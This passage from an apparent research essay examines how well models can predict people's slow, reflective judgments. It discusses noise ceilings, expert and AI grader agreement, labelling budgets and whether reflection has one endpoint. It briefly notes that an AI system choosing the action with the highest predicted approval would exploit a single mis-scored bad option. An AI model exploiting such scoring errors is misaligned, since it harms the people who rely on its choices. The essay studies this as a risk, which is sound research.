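| Median questions per person | 5 | 5 |

The "slow" judgments came after eight minutes at most, and people could stop early, so some took under 30 seconds.

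Evans and colleagues then tested how well various methods predicted the slow judgments. They measured this by mean squared error. For example, a prediction of 60% when the person said 90% has a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09.

| Prediction | Error, political claims | Error, Fermi comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
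| People's average judgment, given the correct answer | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Estimate from everyone's judgments of the same question | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| The same, after removing 97% of slow judgments from training | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| Neural network with a profile of each person and question | 0.130 | 0.136 |

Always giving the correct answer predicted participants' slow judgments of political claims less well than always answering 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong. Its error of 0.242 is also the participants' own error, since the squared distance between a judgment and the truth is the same whichever one counts as the prediction. Answering 50% to every claim would have given them an error of 0.25, so their slow judgments were barely more accurate than having no opinion, at least by the standard of Politifact's verdicts. The figures imply that they gave the correct answer an average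 probability of about 65%. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped, and a model that predicted slow judgments perfectly would still be poor at fact-checking.

The most successful method without access to the correct answers also did not use information about who had made each judgment. Evans and colleagues had expected the neural networks to do better, since these could in principle learn that one person knows science and another knows sport. To check whether people differed in accuracy, they ranked participants on a random half of the data and measured their accuracy on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally accurate.

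Five questions per person are too few to reliably measure differences in people's average errors. Suppose people's true average errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, while one person's error varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3. After five questions, only about 12% of the variance in people's observed average errors would reflect real differences between them. After 100 questions, about 74% would. Even 100 questions would not be enough to tell whether Bob's odd answer to one of them reflected a lasting view or something particular to that session, because he answered each question in only one session.

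A person's slow answer is a revision of their fast answer, so it can't serve as a second measurement. If someone misreads a claim in the first 30 seconds, both answers may share the mistake, whereas in a fresh session they might read the claim correctly. But the two answers should differ when research turns up something useful, and that difference isn't noise. So the correlation between fast and slow answers could be higher or lower than the correlation between two slow judgments made from scratch.

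We can't tell how good an error of 0.123 is without fresh repeats. For a model with no information about the particular session, the lowest possible expected error is half the mean squared difference between two independent slow judgments of the same question by the same person. If the two judgments typically differed by 20 percentage points, this minimum would be 0.02, and most of the model's error would be avoidable. With a typical difference of 45 points, the minimum would be 0.10, and the model would already be close to it.

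Comparing different people's judgments of the same question can give a rough minimum error for a model that isn't given the person's identity. Ought's published data contain roughly 2.6 slow judgments per Fermi question and 1.5 per political claim. But this method counts lasting differences between people as noise, so it can't be used to estimate how well a model could predict a particular person's judgments.

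### Professionals who grade AI systems' work

More recent datasets get their judgments from professionals who grade the output of AI systems. For GDPval, a test of AI systems on realistic office work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had experts from 44 occupations compare AI systems' work with a human professional's. HealthBench, another OpenAI dataset, contains physicians' verdicts on whether AI systems' medical answers meet particular criteria, and Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed how often the physicians disagreed. Experts judged political lean for *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) and scored answers to business cases for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026). All four also compared an AI grader with people:

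| Source | Experts with each other | AI grader with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 70.8% agreement | 65.7% agreement |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Split on 22.5% of cases | F1 of 0.71 |
| *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 | F1 of 0.79 against the experts' consensus |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | 46.7% of pairs within 10 points | 40% within 10 points |

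The GDPval judgments are slow, with each comparison taking a grader over an hour. The experts who set the tasks had 14 years' experience on average. For each of the 220 tasks in the public subset, every AI system produced three pieces of work and three experts graded each one, for 1,980 comparisons per system. Unless the experts ranked several pieces at once, grading one system took about a year of full-time work.

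Patwardhan and colleagues describe their AI grader as only 5% below the agreement between experts, but its gap to the noise ceiling is probably larger. If we ignore ties, which earned half credit, the experts' agreement rate of 70.8% implies a ceiling between 71% and 82%, so the AI grader could be as much as 17 points below it.

The percentages also don't correct for agreement by chance. Agreement was highest for the weakest AI systems, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to their work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. But the same pattern could arise because one side won most of the comparisons. GPT-4o's work won only 12.5% of the time, and two graders who picked winners at random at that rate would agree on 78% of comparisons. For a system that wins half the time, they would agree on only 50%. The AI grader, which runs on GPT-5, also agreed less well with experts about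 the work of strong OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own answers.

HealthBench has far more judgments, 60,896 from 186 physicians, but usually only two per case. In 77% of their judgments, physicians said the answer met the criterion, so two physicians would often agree by chance, and the raw agreement is misleadingly high here too. Corrected for chance, their agreement (kappa) is about 0.38.

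Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench verdicts to physicians' overall leniency and 15.8% to the criterion. They interpret the remaining 81.8% as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between AI answers that meet a criterion and those that fail it. Judging by how often physicians disagreed, disagreement accounts for about 62% of the variance, which is still a large share, and real differences between cases judged on the same criterion account for about 22%.

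In the same study, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the question left out context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Developers might therefore get more repeatable labels by writing clearer cases, although these factors explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

*ClinConsensus* (2026) is closer to a parallel-panel design because it used two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45. The groups made 82,500 matched decisions about Chinese AI systems' medical answers. However, 80 of the 90 physicians in the larger group were residents, while the smaller group had none, so disagreement between the groups could come from seniority as well as from chance differences between panels.

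High overall agreement often hides disagreement about rare verdicts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged the individual points made in reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of scientists agreed on whether a point was correct 85.8% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.28, which is conventionally labelled "fair". Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic that falls much less when verdicts are lopsided, was 0.82, which is labelled "almost perfect". By a rough calculation, when one scientist called a point incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time.

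*BIABench* (2026), which tests AI agents on analyzing microscope images, had one expert check the agents' work without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. The expert and the judge agreed 97% of the time on critical requirements. But the expert marked only eight of 221 items as failed, and the judge caught only four of those. Because only one expert checked the work, we can't tell whether a second would have failed the same eight items.

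Experts' ratings can also differ by more than the effect under study. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared AI agents with and without added instructions for a research task. The difference in quality was 0.39 points, while two experts' ratings of the same work differed by 0.67 points on average. Averaging ratings over enough work could still reveal a difference of 0.39, but this study was small, and the intraclass correlation for a single rating was −0.15. The paper therefore treats its results as exploratory.

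### Dividing accuracy by people's own consistency

All of these comparisons are between different experts. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) instead compared a model's accuracy with how consistently people repeated their own answers. They interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model and had it answer survey questions as each person would. On the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and behaviour, the model matched about 69% of people's answers. People matched about 81% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 85%.

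Normalising is reasonable in principle, since nobody can expect a model to predict answers that people themselves don't repeat. But the ratio starts well above zero. Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers, and the most common answer to each question is right 60% of the time:

| Prediction | Raw accuracy | Divided by 80% | Share of the gap between 60% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 60% | 75% | 0% |
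| Model with interviews | 68% | 85% | 40% |

A method that uses no information about the individual already scores 75%. The model gets nearly a third of the answers wrong and closes only 40% of the gap between that crude baseline and people's own consistency, yet its score of 85% looks close to perfect.

A model's accuracy can exceed a person's consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers to yes/no questions, a perfect model would match about 89% of their answers, for a normalised accuracy of 111%. An accuracy of 68% is 77% of that ceiling, compared with 85% of the person's consistency.

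Averaging the ratio over people creates another problem. Suppose Alice repeats 95% of her answers and the model predicts 76% of them, and Bob repeats 65% of his and the model predicts 60%. The normalised accuracy is 80% for Alice and 92% for Bob, so the model appears to understand Bob better even though it predicts fewer of his answers. A sample with more people like Bob could raise the average even if the model had learned nothing more about anyone. This matters for moral judgments because the people with the least stable answers in the kidney study were also the hardest to predict.

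Survey answers take seconds, so Park and colleagues' result is weak evidence about slow judgments. Their method would still work if some experts deliberated on the same cases twice, but the experts would probably remember their first verdicts, which would inflate their consistency and lower the model's normalised accuracy. Retesting an AI system is easier. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) had Claude Code grade the same university exams in two sessions a week apart. The human grades came from a single lecturer, so the study could measure Claude Code's consistency but not how far two lecturers would agree.

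The raw accuracy, the retest consistency and the accuracy of a simple guess are more informative than the ratio alone.

### A model judge that beat every pair of people

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, studied whether AI image generators benefit from writing a plan before they draw. They used an AI judge to score how well each image matched a description, from 0 to 2. To check the judge, they had four people rate 168 of the images. The judge's kappa with the majority human rating was 0.73, which Xu and colleagues point out is higher than the kappa between any two of the people.

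But the judge's score of 0.73 measures agreement with the majority of four people, which is easier to match than one person's ratings. Against individual annotators, the judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58, and the average between two annotators was 0.53. The judge therefore agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, or slightly better.

People also score higher against a consensus. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians had an F1 of 0.76 with each other, but 0.86 and 0.90 against the adjudicated labels. An AI grader that scored 0.80 against the adjudicated labels would beat the agreement between physicians while doing worse than either of them on the same target. (The physicians probably have an advantage, since adjudicated labels usually start from the original graders' own verdicts.)

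Xu and colleagues give one nearly fair comparison. The judge's correlation with the average of all four annotators was 0.70, while each annotator's correlation with the average of the other three was between 0.59 and 0.66. An average of four is slightly less noisy than an average of three, but adjusting for that lowers the judge's figure only to about 0.68. So the judge may have been a little closer to the group's view than a typical annotator. Its correlation was still well below the ceiling of about 0.90 estimated from these figures.

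In a further test, two annotators rated images for 40 new descriptions, each drawn under four conditions. The judge rated images 0.38 points higher when the generator received a short, accurate description than when it wrote its own long plan, but the annotators rated them only 0.03 points higher. The earlier results had not shown this weakness in the judge. Xu and colleagues dropped the claim that the short description was better and said only that the two were equal. The gap between judge and annotators was 2.2 standard errors and the largest of four comparisons, so it could be partly luck. But a second AI judge also failed to confirm a similar advantage on two other image generators.

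A judge can agree with individual people as well as another person would and still be biased towards one condition. Averaging over more images doesn't remove this bias. Xu and colleagues had already tested for such biases on the first 168 images, but with 21 images per condition they could not have detected a bias smaller than about 0.45 points.

Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MSI-Bench*, make a similar claim about an AI judge that checks the responses of voice assistants. Its kappa with individual annotators was 0.63, compared with 0.56 between annotators. Here both figures measure agreement with individual annotators, but the annotators saw the judge's written evidence before giving their verdicts, which could have drawn them towards its conclusions. In the business-case study, only 40% of the AI grader's scores were within ten points of the human ones, yet annotators who saw its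 scores called them acceptable or mainly acceptable 96% of the time, so people who accept a verdict would not necessarily have reached it themselves.

### How to spend a fixed budget

A developer with a budget of 500 slow judgments should usually use the training judgments to label new cases and keep some repeated judgments for testing. The right number of repeats depends on how much new cases cost and what the test is for.

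In simple linear regression, the error in a model trained on the judgments is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/k}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of cases, *k* the number of judgments per case, $\sigma^2$ the noise in one judgment and $\tau^2$ the variation between cases that the model can't capture. If judgments are the only cost, one judgment per case gives the smallest error. If obtaining a case costs *c* and judging it once costs *d*, the best number of judgments per case is about

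$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{c}{d}}$$

Suppose the noise is three times as large as the variation the model can't capture. Political claims take almost no time to find, while researching one might take five days, so the formula gives an optimum of one judgment per claim. In GDPval's public subset, a task takes a professional about 9.5 hours on average, and grading takes a little over an hour. If a developer had to pay for that work to create each training case, about five judgments per case would be best.

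In *ClinAlign* (2026), models trained on a larger set of medical questions did better on five of seven measures than models trained with grading criteria that physicians had revised. This evidence about breadth is only loosely related, because the study did not compare repeated judgments of the same cases with judgments of new ones.

The 2018 data suggest that mixing fast and slow judgments can also save money. Removing 97% of the slow judgments, along with most of the intermediate ones, would have cut the maximum answering time by about 90%. On political claims, the best method still kept about 70% of its advantage over always guessing 50%, and on Fermi comparisons it kept 60%. Fast and slow answers were unusually similar in this dataset, so fast answers would probably be a worse substitute for judgments that take days.

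Fast judgments can't replace slow ones in the test set. How many slow judgments each test case needs depends on what the developer wants to know. One per case is enough to find out which of two models predicts better. Independent noise adds the same amount to both models' expected squared errors, so it doesn't bias the difference between them, and adding cases makes the estimate of that difference more precise.

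A developer needs at least two fresh judgments of the same case to measure how far a model's prediction is from the true score *T*. If the model predicts *f* and the judgments are $X_1$ and $X_2$, the product $(f - X_1)(f - X_2)$ has an expected value of $(f - T)^2$, the model's squared error. The noise cancels on average because the errors in the two judgments are unrelated.

The best number of judgments per case is then about

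$$k = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

where *D* is the model's mean squared error against the true scores. (This assumes that both kinds of error follow bell curves.) Suppose that 40% of the variance in judgments comes from the cases and 60% is noise, and that the model captures half of what comes from the cases. *D* is then 0.2, and the formula gives four judgments per case. With 500 judgments in total, the standard error of the estimate of *D* would be:

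| Judgments per case | Cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | *D* can't be estimated |
| 2 | 250 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 125 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.052 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.065 |

The estimate requires at least two judgments, and any number from two to ten gives similar precision. As models improve, *D* shrinks and noise makes up a larger share of the difference between the model and the labels, so more repeats become worthwhile.

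A developer who wants both a precise comparison between models and an estimate of the ceiling can collect one judgment on most test cases and more than one on the rest. The cases with repeated judgments have to be a random sample. Developers often get second opinions only on disputed or difficult cases, which makes sense for correcting labels but would make the whole test set look noisier than it is.

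The repeats also have to include every source of variation that the developer counts as noise. If the labels come from panels, each repeat needs a new panel, because otherwise the estimate of *D* would count the panel effect as model error.

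## Whether a high score shows that a model predicts what reflection would conclude

Suppose a developer spends her budget well. She collects fresh repeats, estimates the noise ceiling from them, and finds that her model scores just below it on cases it has never seen. She might then claim that the model has learned what people would conclude on reflection. Her argument runs:

1. The labels record what reflection concludes about each case.
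2. The model predicts the labels of new cases about as well as any model could.
3. So the model has learned what reflection would conclude.

Both premises are open to doubt, and the conclusion doesn't follow even if they are true.

### What the labels record

A label records how one run of one format turned out. Alice's first five days on the Romney claim ended at 0% and her second five days at 80%, and a dataset with one label per claim would contain whichever verdict the developer collected. Repeating the deliberation reveals this noise, but not an error that every run shares. Such an error makes the labels look more reliable.

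Suppose the conclusions people would reach after thorough reflection have a variance of 5 across claims, and noise adds a variance of 2. Suppose also that everyone who researches these claims starts from the same encyclopedia, which is wrong about some of them. Its mistakes add an error with a variance of 3 that is unrelated to the other two and recurs in every rating of the same claim.

| | Without the shared error | With the shared error |
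|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rating | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Ceiling on a model's correlation with one rating | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Best label predictor's correlation with thorough reflection | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The developer can measure the first two rows, and both improve. She can't measure the last one.

When researchers can check slow judgments against known answers, the judgments are often wrong. In Evans's pilot data, 59% of people's quickest answers to Fermi comparisons were right, and 79% of their slowest. On political claims, accuracy rose only from 56% to 65% after up to nine minutes of research, and even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds. Their confidence grew faster than their accuracy, so their squared error on political claims tended to rise with time, and a model that predicted their judgments perfectly would have been overconfident too.

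Whether extra thought helps also depends on the arguments people are given to consider. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic was correct, such as two accounts of US policy on supersonic aircraft. People then read a debate in which two copies of an AI model each defended one statement, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so over four in ten of their considered answers were still wrong. When a single AI consultant argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy hardly changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

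Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges deliberate after the debate. In panels of similar judges (apparently AI models), outnumbered members were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one, even when the members who were right had been more confident. Several such panels that start with the same majority mistake will tend to agree with one another and all be wrong. The pattern reversed in panels of more varied judges, which is a reason to vary who sits on a panel even if the labels then look less consistent.

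### Whether reflection has a single endpoint

The argument also assumes that reflection would reach a single conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) doubts this in *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay about ethics. He examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value, for example one who had all the relevant information. He had found this view attractive, but he worries that what the idealised person values could depend on the path their reflection takes. In his example, a man meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had first met someone else, he would have ended up with different values. Carlsmith thinks the same could be true of an idealised reasoner who eventually reads every book, because the books she reads early may affect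 how she responds to the later ones.

Having all the facts may not be enough to resolve conflicts between a person's values either. Philosophers often describe careful moral thought as a search for reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone's judgments about particular cases fit their general principles. People get there by adjusting each to the other. One of Carlsmith's examples is a man who believes three things:

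- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is fine to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

He can become consistent by giving up any one of these beliefs. Depending on which he drops, he will think he may let the child drown, that he must give the money away, or that distance matters morally. He can't settle which to drop by learning more about suits or children. His choice depends on how much weight he gives to simple principles compared with his intuitions. In science, people can favour whatever weighting has led to true theories before, but Carlsmith points out that someone who holds this view of value has no independent moral truth to check a weighting against.

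*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model of reflective equilibrium in which an agent adjusts a set of commitments and a theory meant to systematise them until they fit each other. In simulations, a given starting point usually leads to one equilibrium but sometimes to several. Different starting points often lead to different equilibria, but there are far fewer equilibria than starting points. If people reason at all like this, reflection rules out a great many positions but doesn't narrow them to one.

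Another problem is that people usually label one case at a time. A judge who considers the drowning child on Monday and the donation on Tuesday may never notice that her verdicts conflict. A model that predicted both verdicts perfectly would reproduce the conflict, whereas reflecting on all her judgments together would presumably remove it. Carro and colleagues ran a related test, asking some people after the debate about a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transferable benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise gives no real evidence of transfer.

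It need not be a disaster if reflection has several possible endpoints. Carlsmith observes that a person's possible idealised selves may disagree about a lot and still agree that devoting one's life to eating bricks would be a mistake. Many endpoints are acceptable to a developer who mainly wants a model to reject terrible actions, provided that they all reject the same actions. Whether they do is an empirical question. Two sets of NeurIPS committees flagged almost entirely different papers for ethical review, which is not encouraging.

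### Three ways to defend the labels

The developer could average over many runs. This would remove occasion noise, and also panel effects if each run used a new panel. It would not remove the effect of the encyclopedia, so even with an unlimited number of ratings per claim, the average would correlate at only 0.79 with what thorough reflection would conclude.

She could instead define the target as the result of a stated procedure. Deliberative polling is a good candidate. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), it aims to find out what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue with enough time and resources to consider it. The organisers poll a random sample, give participants balanced reading material, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. If the target is what such a poll would find on average, the labels are unbiased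 by definition, and someone can test the claim by running the poll again.

This defence works, but it lets the developer conclude only that the model predicts what a certain kind of poll would find. Anyone who wants to act on the prediction must also believe that the poll is a good way to decide the question. The definition may also be vaguer than it looks. Two committees could write quite different booklets that are both balanced, so the procedure must either specify the booklet or count the choice of booklet as part of the noise.

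The boldest reply is that there is no fact beyond what the procedure concludes, so the encyclopedia can't introduce an error. This reply is available only for questions of value, and even there it faces the problem of choosing the procedure. It doesn't work for the Romney claim, because Massachusetts had budgets and payrolls whatever anyone concluded about them.

One option is to use whatever procedure the person currently favours, but people can be undecided about procedures too, and can change their minds about one when they see what it concludes. Someone who learns that her preferred way of reflecting would make her abandon a value she cherishes may reasonably decide the procedure is flawed.

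Letting her idealised self choose the procedure is circular. A process that turns people into fanatics will probably also make them grateful for it, so Carlsmith writes that "self-ratification is too cheap". The same objection applies to Christiano's definition, under which an oracle's answers are a person's considered judgment if consulting the oracle wouldn't change those answers. Several sets of answers could pass that test, perhaps including a set that the person trusts because consulting the oracle persuaded them to.

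A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay suggests a stricter version, in which people improve the process in small steps and those at each step must approve the next. A developer could imitate this by having people who had deliberated for an hour approve the design of a day-long process, whose participants would then approve a week-long one. A strange process would then be less likely to be accepted just because its own participants endorse it. But the same reader concedes that even early steps can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Carlsmith ultimately treats idealised selves as advisers whom a person can choose whether to follow. If he is right, even a model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would provide only advice, and someone would still have to decide whether to take it.

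### A high score from copying fast verdicts

Suppose the labels are beyond reproach. A model could still score close to the ceiling without having learned anything about the effects of reflection.

Take 1,000 cases with yes/no verdicts. In 900 of them, the slow verdict usually matches the fast one, and each fresh deliberation has a 95% chance of returning that usual verdict. In the other 100, the slow verdict usually reverses the fast one, and each fresh deliberation has a 70% chance of returning the usual slow verdict. The best possible model always predicts the usual slow verdict, so the ceiling is

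$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 92.5\%$$

A model that merely copies the fast verdict does just as well on the 900 cases. On the other 100 it is right only when a deliberation happens to go the unusual way, so it scores

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 88.5\%$$

| Prediction | 900 cases where slow matches fast | 100 cases where slow reverses fast | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another slow verdict | 90.5% | 58% | 87.3% |
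| Copy of the fast verdict | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
| Usual slow verdict, for half the reversals | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Usual slow verdict, for every case | 95% | 70% | 92.5% |

The copying model misses the usual slow verdict in all 100 cases where deliberation tends to change the answer, and those cases were the reason to pay for slow judgments. It still reaches 96% of the ceiling and matches a slow verdict more often than a second slow verdict does, so a developer could easily describe it as better than human.

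A small test set makes this harder to notice. With 200 cases, the four-point gap between the copying model and the ceiling is less than two standard errors, and the copying model would score 92.5% or more by chance about 4% of the time.

Only a minority of answers seem to reverse in real data too. Evans's pilot extended people's time three times, and their answers crossed 50% in 12%, 11% and 5% of cases at the successive extensions for political claims, and in 13%, 13% and 6% for Fermi comparisons. Many first answers were exactly 50%, so they had no side to switch from. Reversals were more common in the debate experiment. At least 16% of people must have switched answers for accuracy to rise as much as it did, so copying their first answers would have matched at most 84% of their second ones.

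A simple remedy is to record a fast verdict for every test case and report where the model's score falls between the score for copying those verdicts and the highest possible score. In the table, the copying model gets 0%, the model that finds half the reversals gets 50%, and the best possible model gets 100%.

The second premise has another weakness in the phrase "new cases". A test set normally resembles the training set, but an AI system that acts on a model's predictions will look for the action with the highest predicted approval. Suppose the system has 1,000 options. The model scores 999 of them correctly, none higher than 9 out of 10, but gives a 10 to an action that people would rate 2 if they looked into it. The model's average error is only 0.008 points, which would look excellent on a test, but the system will choose the bad action every time.

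### When considered verdicts split or change

A developer also has to decide what the model should output when considered verdicts disagree. Keswani and colleagues ask which judgment an AI system should follow when a person's moral judgment changes: the earlier one, the later one, their average or neither. They think it depends on why the judgment changed. Some training methods give more weight to recent choices, which makes sense if people have really changed their views. If their answers are partly random, it makes sense to use a method designed to tolerate noisy labels.

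If the developer wants to estimate a person's current view from two ratings, she doesn't have to choose between the latest and the average. Let *r* be the reliability within a session and *s* the correlation between the person's underlying views in the two sessions. In the best linear estimate, the weight on the older rating relative to the newer one is

$$\frac{s(1-r)}{1-rs^2}$$

For the three judges discussed earlier, whose neighbouring sessions all correlated at 0.70, the weights would be:

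| Source of the judge's instability | *r* | *s* | Weight on the older rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All noise | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Some of each | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| All real change | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |

The plain average is best for the judge in the top row, and the latest rating is best for the judge in the bottom row. For a judge in between, the older rating should still get some weight.

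This calculation assumes that the current view is the one to follow. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn her into an egoist. She thinks of this change as brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would regard her new outlook as an insight. A formula that always favours recent views would favour the egoist's view, however much the altruist objected beforehand.

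An average is also a poor summary when people disagree. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, the spread of opinion sometimes grew after deliberation and sometimes shrank. The average could be the same in both cases. A predicted distribution would show the difference, and the log score rewards a model for predicting that distribution accurately.

A predicted 60% chance of approval could mean that everyone is unsure or that people firmly disagree. More time might help people who are unsure, while a lasting disagreement calls for a vote or a compromise. A model can learn to tell these situations apart only if the labels include repeated verdicts from the same people and identify who gave each one. A system that has to act also needs a rule for turning 60% into a decision, and the rule should probably be stricter for irreversible actions than for choosing a restaurant.

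The last option is for the model to decline to answer. If the scoring deducts 1 point for a wrong answer and *c* points for declining, the model should answer only when the likelier verdict has a probability above 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, a well-calibrated model would answer the 900 cases in the earlier example and decline the 100 contested ones. A model that copied fast verdicts and was 95% confident in all of them would answer every case.

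Declining a case is useful only if the case is then handled better. Sending a contested case to another deliberation just draws one more sample, which produces the rarer verdict 30% of the time. It makes more sense to pass the case to people who have new information or the authority to settle it. For people whose own answers are unstable, Keswani and colleagues suggest that developers could point out the inconsistencies to them or keep presenting cases until their preferences settle.

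The distribution is generally the most useful of the four outputs because a developer can use it to compute an average or decide when the model should decline, but can't recover the distribution from an average. If views change over time, the model should predict a distribution for a stated date.

### Four tests that would support the claim

To show that a model has learned more than the recurring patterns in its training labels, a developer has to test it on cases where following those patterns would lead to the wrong verdict.

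She could first test whether the model predicts the judgments of new panels, made up of people who contributed no training labels and who deliberate on new cases under the same rules. If it did, that would show that the model predicts what panels of this kind have in common and hasn't just learned the views of one group.

Evaluators should also compare a model's result with a prediction that opinions don't change. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors, using AI agents based on real respondents' survey records. The agents matched neither the panel's opening opinions nor its later changes. Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming went from 57.0% to 59.2%. In one simulated panel it went from 47.0% to 44.2%, and in another from 69.5% to 45.0%.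 Repeating the real panel's opening figure would have missed the final figure by only about two points, so a model that predicted the final figure correctly would not have shown much understanding of deliberation.

A test in a different format shows whether the model has learned the peculiarities of the procedure that produced its labels. In the earlier example of pooled labels, 60% of the variance in panels' verdicts came from the cases and 15% from the way a format affects particular cases. Two models trained on in-person verdicts could then have these correlations with a single panel's verdicts:

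| What the model predicts perfectly | In-person panel | Mail panel |
|---|---|---|
| The average in-person verdict | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Only what all formats have in common | 0.77 | 0.77 |

A developer who tested only on in-person panels would choose the first model. If she wants verdicts that don't depend on the format, the second is better, despite its lower score on the original test. Passing the new test shows that the model's predictions stay accurate across the formats she tried. The test is most informative if the new format differs in a way that might change the verdicts. A mail panel that used the same encyclopedia would repeat the encyclopedia's errors, so at least one format should use different sources.

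Testing on cases where slow verdicts reverse fast ones shows most directly whether the model predicts the effect of deliberation. The difficulty is finding the cases. In the example with 1,000 cases, a single slow verdict will reverse the fast one in about 115. Of these, 70 are cases that deliberation usually reverses, and the other 45 are accidents. Scoring the models against the same verdicts that the developer used to pick the cases would give the copying model 0%, which is unfair to it. She should score them against a fresh slow verdict:

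| How she picks the cases | Cases | Accidental reversals | Copy of the fast verdict | Usual slow verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slow verdict reversed the fast one | 115 | 39% | 55% | 80% |
| Two slow verdicts both reversed it | 51 | 4% | 33% | 71% |

Requiring two reversals removes nearly all the accidents and widens the gap between the models, but each case then needs three slow verdicts. The test set must also include cases where deliberation does not change the verdict, because otherwise a model could pass by reversing every fast verdict. A model that does well on both kinds of case can predict when further thought will change people's answers, at least when that thought is similar in length and kind to the deliberation that produced the labels.

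The remaining test uses later verdicts by the same people. The developer has them judge some cases twice, several months apart, and keeps those cases out of the training data. Most verdicts won't have changed, so the developer learns little from the model's overall score on the later ones and more from its score on the cases where the verdict changed. If all the changes were noise, any model that gives one prediction per case would match the later verdict in about half of these cases. If the model matches it in 140 of 200, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The model would have predicted conclusions that these people had not yet reached, perhaps because it had learned from others who had already changed their minds in the same way.

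A model might predict people's later conclusions even if those conclusions did not come from reflection. In the kidney study, about half the participants, those with the most stable answers, relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them, possibly because of fatigue. A model that exaggerated the importance of that feature could have predicted many of their later answers. The developer would need people's written reasons to tell fatigue from reflection.
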